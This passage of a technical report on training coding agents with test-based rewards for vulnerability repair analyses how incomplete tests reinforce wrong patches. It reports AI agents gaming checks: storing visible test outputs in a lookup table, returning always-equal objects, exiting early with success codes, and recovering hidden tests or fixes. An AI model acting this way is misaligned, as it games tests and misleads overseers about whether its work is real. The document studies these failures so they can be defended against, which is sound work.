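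Hidden tests can also leak through their results. Suppose an agent can submit as often as it likes and learns each time which of T1 to T4 failed. It could write a patch that rejects every length above some limit, then raise the limit when T4 fails and lower it when T3 fails. Any limit from 64 to 149 passes all four tests, but only 64 is right. An agent that started at 128 would pass and stop, even though lengths 65 to 128 would still overflow the buffer.

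During the AI Cyber Challenge, a system could learn whether its patch had built and passed the functional tests, and it could then submit a better one. The organisers ran the pooled exploits only after the deadline, so no system could keep adjusting a patch until it stopped them all. A repair reward can work the same way. The agent sees the results of the visible tests while it works, and the hidden tests run once, on its final patch.

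Hidden tests still influence the model through the reward, so only the held-out tests can show whether the reward worked. The held-out tests should come from a different source. If one person writes 100 tests and sets 20 aside at random, those 20 are likely to miss the same kinds of bugs as the other 80. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, patches made with one suite often did poorly on a suite from another source. For a trained model, holding out whole projects is even better, because the model may have learned patterns specific to the projects it trained on.

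A held-out test stops being independent once the builder uses its results to change the reward or choose one model over another. The builder can then move it into the hidden group and write a replacement.

### Keeping tests and fixes out of reach

All of this assumes that the agent can't read the hidden tests or change how they run. The AI Cyber Challenge's submission format helped ensure this. Each system submitted only its edits, and the organisers applied them to their own copy of the original source, one patch at a time, so anything else the system had changed on its own machine had no effect on the score.

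A repair reward can work the same way, keeping edits to the program's source and discarding edits to the tests, the build settings and the scoring script. Discarding these edits is better than penalising them, because a careful agent may add its own test, as the agent that repaired Fiber did.

The reference patch needs the same protection as the hidden tests, and it's best to keep both on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested on hard tasks tried to recover the known fix or the hidden tests, even though neither was there.

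## What an optimiser learns from an incomplete test suite

Some wrong patches will pass even if an agent can't read or tamper with the hidden tests. An optimiser reinforces those patches as strongly as the correct ones, so the damage depends on how often the model writes each kind.

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts at a bug are correct and pass the tests, a share $q$ are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. By the same reasoning as in the audit formula,

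$$\text{correct share of passing patches} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.30$, 40% of attempts pass but only a quarter of those are correct.

Now let the system try up to $n$ times and submit the first patch that passes. It reaches the next attempt with probability $1-p-q$, so the chance that it submits a correct patch is

$$p + (1-p-q)\,p + \dots + (1-p-q)^{n-1}p = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^n\right]$$

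The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Ten attempts raise it from 40% to 99.4%, but the chance of submitting a correct patch rises only from 10% to 24.8%, while the chance of submitting a wrong one rises from 30% to 74.5%.

Better tests lower $q$. The second column below shows the same model, with the same 10% of correct attempts, under tests that accept far fewer wrong ones:

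| | q = 0.30 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt passes | 40% | 12% |
| Correct share of passing patches | 25% | 83% |
| At least one of ten attempts passes | 99.4% | 72.1% |
| The system submits a correct patch within ten attempts | 24.8% | 60.1% |
| The system submits a wrong patch within ten attempts | 74.5% | 12.0% |

With the better tests, the system passes less often but produces more than twice as many correct patches, so someone choosing a suite by its pass rate would pick the worse one.

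Further attempts don't help much, because the chance of submitting a correct patch can never exceed $p/(p+q)$, however much computing power is used. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Stroebl and colleagues on this limit.

The calculation treats attempts as independent. If an agent reads the error log before retrying, $p$ and $q$ change from one attempt to the next. This helps if the agent uses the log to find the real fault, but in Meta's trial some models removed code more often when they retried within the same conversation.

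Training only on samples that pass the tests has the same limit. If a model learned to imitate its own passing attempts perfectly, its pass rate would rise from 40% to 100% and its rate of correct patches from 10% to 25%. The same tests could not improve it further, because every attempt would pass.

### How training treats two patches with the same reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model a little after each batch of attempts. Together AI, a company that trained a coding agent called DeepSWE-Preview this way, used an all-or-nothing reward based on the project's tests. (The agent is not the benchmark DeepSWE.) A common way to learn from such a reward is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which works roughly like this:

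1. The model makes several attempts at the same bug.
2. The tests give each attempt a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program changes the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose that, in the proportions above, one of ten attempts is a correct patch, three are wrong patches that pass, and six fail. The average reward is 0.4, so each passing patch has an advantage of 0.6 and each failing one has −0.4. The correct patch contributes 0.6 to the total positive advantage and the three wrong ones contribute 1.8, so three quarters of it goes to wrong code.

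If all ten attempts pass, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that bug, even if all ten patches are wrong.

A small model of training shows what can happen over many steps. Suppose there is one bug and a short list of possible patches. The model keeps a score $z_i$ for each patch $i$ and writes that patch with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $r_i$ is the patch's reward and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward, plain gradient training changes each score, on average, in proportion to

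$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Two passing patches have the same $r_i - \bar r$, but the factor $\pi_i$ is larger for the patch that the model already writes more often. That patch's score therefore rises faster.

If the initial probabilities are 10% for a correct patch, 30% for a wrong patch that passes the tests and 60% for a failing patch, solving the equations shows that the correct patch is still at about 10% when the pass rate reaches 90%, while the wrong patch has risen to about 80%. At a 99% pass rate, the correct patch has dropped to about 4% and the wrong patch has risen to about 95%.

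Some training methods cancel the factor $\pi_i$. The ratio of correct to wrong patches then stays at one to three, so the correct patch ends at 25%. These figures are only illustrative, because a real model has no separate score for every patch. Under either method, the correct patch never earns a higher reward than the wrong one. The outcome depends on what the model tended to write before training, and on whether training on other bugs makes either patch more likely.

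### Why refusing every input may be easy to learn

That last condition is a reason to worry about refusals like patch C, which returned an error for every message. The argument below is not an experimental result.

Suppose a model trains on 100 vulnerabilities with only an exploit test for each, and makes ten attempts at each bug. In 5% of attempts it writes a patch that refuses all input, and in 10% it writes the real fix. One round of training then rewards about 50 patches that refuse all input and 100 real fixes.

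The refusals are nearly identical edits that return an error at the top of the vulnerable function. A weight change that makes this edit more likely for one bug probably makes it more likely for the others too. The real fixes have less in common. The fix for `read_name` compares a length with a limit, the fix for PHP's `range()` checks the types of its endpoints, and one of the mruby fixes changes a compiler. So each round has about 50 rewarded examples of refusal but only about one of each particular fix.

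Refusal is also more dependable because it always passes the exploit test, while an attempt at a real fix may fail to compile or miss the cause of the bug.

Functional tests remove this advantage only if enough bugs have them. Let $s$ be the share of bugs with a functional test that rejects a refusal, and suppose the model can't distinguish those bugs from the rest. Refusing everything gets an average reward of $1-s$, while attempting the real fix gets an average reward equal to the model's success rate. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, refusal gets the higher reward unless at least 70% of the bugs have such a test. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the figure is 95%. A builder with little time for writing tests should therefore make sure the hardest bugs have a test with valid input, since refusal has the largest advantage there.

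There are two good objections to this argument. First, real fixes also share techniques, such as tracing a bad value back to where it enters the program, and that skill may carry over from bug to bug as well as refusing all input does. Second, training can only reinforce what the model tries, so it can't reinforce refusing all input if the model never writes a patch that does this.

The available evidence is indirect. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to make models learn to cheat. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, each paired with a secure checker that did not affect the reward. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

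The group trained models of the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the difference between the two checkers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were buggy attempts at a correct solution that the weaker checker happened to accept.

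The slow learning is reassuring, but it may have happened because there were 26 kinds of exploit and no single trick worked on every problem. Refusal would work on every bug under an exploit-only reward. EleutherAI suspects instead that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to the next. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that comes closer to the case where one bad habit is rewarded on every task. A coding agent acts by writing tool calls, which are short structured commands to run a program or edit a file. The software that read these calls repaired some malformed ones, so an agent could write a malformed call, still fix the bug and receive the full reward.

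A 4-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. With a reward that checked only the repaired calls, performance rose steadily to a plateau of 74.5%. After 42 passes through the tasks, performance started to collapse and the model's output showed formatting faults. When the reward also checked the raw text of each call, the run didn't collapse.

The reward did not penalise a fault shared by every task, and training appeared to be working for a long time before it failed. A short trial might not have revealed the problem. The fault was bad formatting rather than refusal, however, and Liu and colleagues found other causes of instability in the same training system.

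### Random errors and errors a model can seek out

The effect of weak tests on reinforcement learning depends on what kind of mistakes the tests make. Weak tests may therefore still be a concern, even though some research finds that reinforcement learning copes well with mistaken rewards.

Suppose the errors are random. Each time a wrong patch runs, it passes with probability $\alpha$, and each time a correct patch runs, it fails with probability $\beta$. The average rewards differ by

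$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

If a test suite rejects 15% of correct patches and accepts 15% of wrong ones, a correct patch earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15. Training still favours the correct patch, but with a weaker signal. The difference between the two averages, here 0.70, is called Youden's index. Zhang, Rad and colleagues (2026) show in theory that the outcome of training changes sharply with this index. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found little loss when they flipped up to 15% of results at random.

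A missing test produces a different kind of error, one that repeats on every run. If no test sends a valid message, patch C always passes. Suppose that 15% of a model's wrong attempts pass because of a gap like this. The error rate is the same as before, but these attempts get a reward of 1 every time, while the other wrong attempts get 0. Training makes the rewarded wrong attempts more common, so the error rate can rise well above the 15% that an audit before training would find.

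Zhang also cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026) that introduced both kinds of error into arithmetic tasks. Unlike random errors, systematic false acceptances could make training collapse, and the damage depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate.

Unreliable tests can fall between the two kinds. Suppose an exploit for a race condition crashes the program in three runs out of ten. This looks like random error, but a patch that adds a short delay might make the crash very rare without fixing the race condition. If patches can change the odds of an error, the optimiser can learn to write ones that do. Running the exploit more often doesn't fully solve this, but running it under varied timing would help.

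### Training with weak tests and with better ones

Zhang directly tested whether weak suites harm training. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 generated tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 exercises. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and the generated tests in the other. The two conditions were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps.

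Zhang chose the main hypothesis and the method of analysis before collecting the results. On 292 held-out exercises, scored with the generated tests, the model trained on the better tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the other trained model. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher. Both trained models improved on the original model by about two points.

The weak tests rewarded some incorrect programs. The model trained on them collected 8.37 points more reward during training, without a matching gain on held-out exercises. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the generated tests and judged 48% to be wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty generated tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

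Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model was already making, and didn't teach it to exploit the tests. In most of the persistent cases, the untrained model already made the same kind of mistake. For the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. The share of rewarded programs that failed the better tests didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps.

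This careful experiment counts against the view that any gap in a test suite ruins training. But it can't exclude a loss of up to about 0.75 points, and it covers only small models, short programs and short runs. The weak suites also required correct answers. A program that returned nothing would have failed almost all of them, so no single wrong strategy worked across all the suites.

A small audit predicted in which exercises undeserved reward would be common. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. In the 77 training exercises where this happened at least once, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the generated tests. In the other 173, the figure was 2.1%. A builder with stricter tests for some bugs can use the same method to decide which suites to repair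 first.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect with a bigger model and real repositories. They started from 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference patch. A language model then tried to write plausible but wrong patches from each task description, and ran them. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch received the full reward.

They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, with the condition that the reference patch had to keep passing. That gave them 4,889 tasks with two suites each, the original and the strengthened one. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, once with each set of suites and measured it on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified:

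| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems solved | at most 55.5% up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks "mastered" by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

Training on the weaker tests looked more successful, but the resulting model solved fewer held-out problems. The training program treated a task as mastered and retired it when all eight attempts in a group passed, which may explain some of the loss. If eight wrong patches pass, the program removes the task before the model has learned to solve it. Keeping the task would have given no learning signal anyway, because all eight rewards are equal.

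A low rate of mastery can also come from bad tests. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues checked tasks for agreement between the description, tests and reference patch, then trained one model on 7,500 tasks that passed and another on 7,500 that failed. The first model mastered more of its tasks (35.3% against 23.8%) and did better on held-out problems. The tests for some of the rejected tasks probably required behaviour that the descriptions never mentioned, so correct patches failed. False acceptances raise the rate of mastery and false rejections lower it, so the rate is hard to interpret without held-out results.

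Most of these comparisons used one run per condition, so chance could account for part of the difference between 55.5% and 59.1%. Liu and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified to choose among versions of their model. Zhang's experiment is stronger on both counts.

The two results are compatible because Zhang's audit found a gap in fewer than a third of the training exercises, while Liu and colleagues compared suites that all had a known gap. Liu's experiment is closer to an exploit-only reward, which leaves a gap in every task. The exploit-only reward may be worse still, because the gap is the same each time and one strategy works on every task. Neither experiment trained a model to repair vulnerabilities, so what we say here about exploit-only rewards is an inference from ordinary programming tasks.

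### When more visible tests help and when they don't

Adding tests doesn't always bring the visible score closer to the real quality of the program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SpecBench* with agents that wrote whole programs and revised them until the tests passed. The researchers trained no models, so their results concern search and revision.

Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and two test suites. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features without adding any new requirement. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test does all three in one query. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program $c$ passes and $s_{\text{test}}$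 the share of held-out tests, the gap is

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap. The name is too strong, because a program written with no intent to exploit the tests can also fail when features interact. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

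Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and for longer programs.

To see whether better tests would close the gap, they compared three levels of visible testing:

- tests of single features only
- the same tests plus some that combine features
- those plus combinations about as hard as the held-out tests

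The held-out suite stayed the same. After tests of combined features were added, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that, in the database task, the agent could make the features work together but had no reason to until a test required it. In the compiler task, they argue, the extra tests made conflicting demands on heavily interdependent code, and the agent struggled to satisfy them all. This explanation is plausible, but the database result rests on only 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes the score by about nine percentage points.

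The explanation suggests that it would help anyone building a repair reward to find out why patches fail a new test. If the model can write the right patch but has been writing wrong ones that pass the existing tests, the new test will help. If it can't yet write the right patch, the test will mostly produce failures, and training may also need easier bugs or partial credit. Even then, the test is useful for rejecting bad patches.

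In one run, an agent working on the C compiler first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers there. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

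Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a large standard suite of valid C programs, and it passed all of them. It scored 83.3% on the held-out tests, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. An exploit-only reward has the opposite gap, because it doesn't check whether the program still handles valid inputs correctly.

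### Whether learned hacks spread to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also behave worse elsewhere. The main evidence is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which both Zhang and Rajan cite. Claude models that learned to hack the tests in realistic coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated areas, behaving in ways their developers did not want.

One of those hacks returned an object that compares equal to anything, so every comparison in a test succeeds. Another ended the program with a success code before a test could fail. Unlike patches B and C, both hacks tamper with the test, so they don't look much like deleted functionality.

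Zhang points out that ordinary wrong programs lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider effect, although Zhang's experiment didn't test this. Anthropic found that the effect shrank when the training prompt presented the hack as acceptable, so the model's understanding of its own behaviour appears to matter. If so, a model that removes a feature because it considers this a reasonable repair is less worrying than one that knows the feature is needed and removes it to pass the test. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by reading the code if the patches were identical, which they could be.

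There is more evidence about hacks spreading within coding, and how far they spread depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then gave them problems that allowed 13 other kinds. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

A small amount of bad training data may be enough to start reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning data with 1% cheating examples led to severe hacking during later reinforcement learning. Rajan's estimates of the share of wrong fixes in released training data are higher than 1%, but many of those fixes look like honest mistakes, so the comparison is loose. Others resemble the deletions that pass an exploit test. One rewarded patch made a source-code highlighter load only 400 of its 589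 language components, and the tests still passed.

### Signs to watch during training

The training reward can't reveal the errors it contains, so the builder has to measure other things at regular intervals. The most useful is the result on held-out bugs, judged by tests from another source. Three further measurements point to particular kinds of wrong patch:

| Measurement | What a rise suggests | `read_name` patches it would reveal |
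|---|---|---|
| Held-out exploits that still work | Special cases for known exploits | D, and E on short messages |
| Valid inputs that now return an error | Refusals and over-restrictions | C, E |
| Code removed, or no longer reached on valid input | Deletions and early returns | B, C |

Evaluators can count newly refused inputs by keeping valid inputs that each original program handled and testing a sample of rewarded patches on them. They also need to check the outputs, because patch B returns an empty name instead of an error.

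Counting deleted lines is a cruder measure. It would miss Patch C, which adds a line that returns an error and need not delete anything. A coverage tool would show that the copy never runs on a valid message. Some deletions are also correct, so the developers' own patches for the same bugs are a sensible baseline.

All these measurements should start before training does. From the first training steps, Zhang's model produced wrong programs that passed the tests, and their share stayed flat. A steady share like that is a reason to repair the tests. A rising share, or the same edit appearing across unrelated bugs, suggests that the model is learning to exploit what the tests miss. In either case, somebody should read a sample of the patches before training continues.

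In one run by Liu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 64.2% on held-out problems at step 250, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. The training reward fell by only 3.4% of its value in that time, because it counted every retired task as solved forever. When they retested a sample of the retired tasks, the model's average score had dropped from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The cause was forgetting, not weak tests, but a reward that never rechecks old tasks would hide either problem.

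The held-out evaluation needs the same protection as the reward. Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials with another model, leaving the project's version history and the internet open. In 19 of them, the agent found the answer by one of these routes or by reading the tests. Its measured success rate was 65%, compared with 50% when the researchers closed those routes. Small samples also mislead, because with 100 held-out bugs and one attempt at each, chance alone can move the success rate by about ten percentage points in either direction.

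Subtracting points for a warning sign such as deleted lines would teach the optimiser to avoid deleting lines, perhaps by leaving the old code in place behind a condition that is never true. If patched programs start to refuse more inputs that they used to accept, it's better to add functional tests for those inputs to the reward and keep a fresh set of inputs for monitoring.
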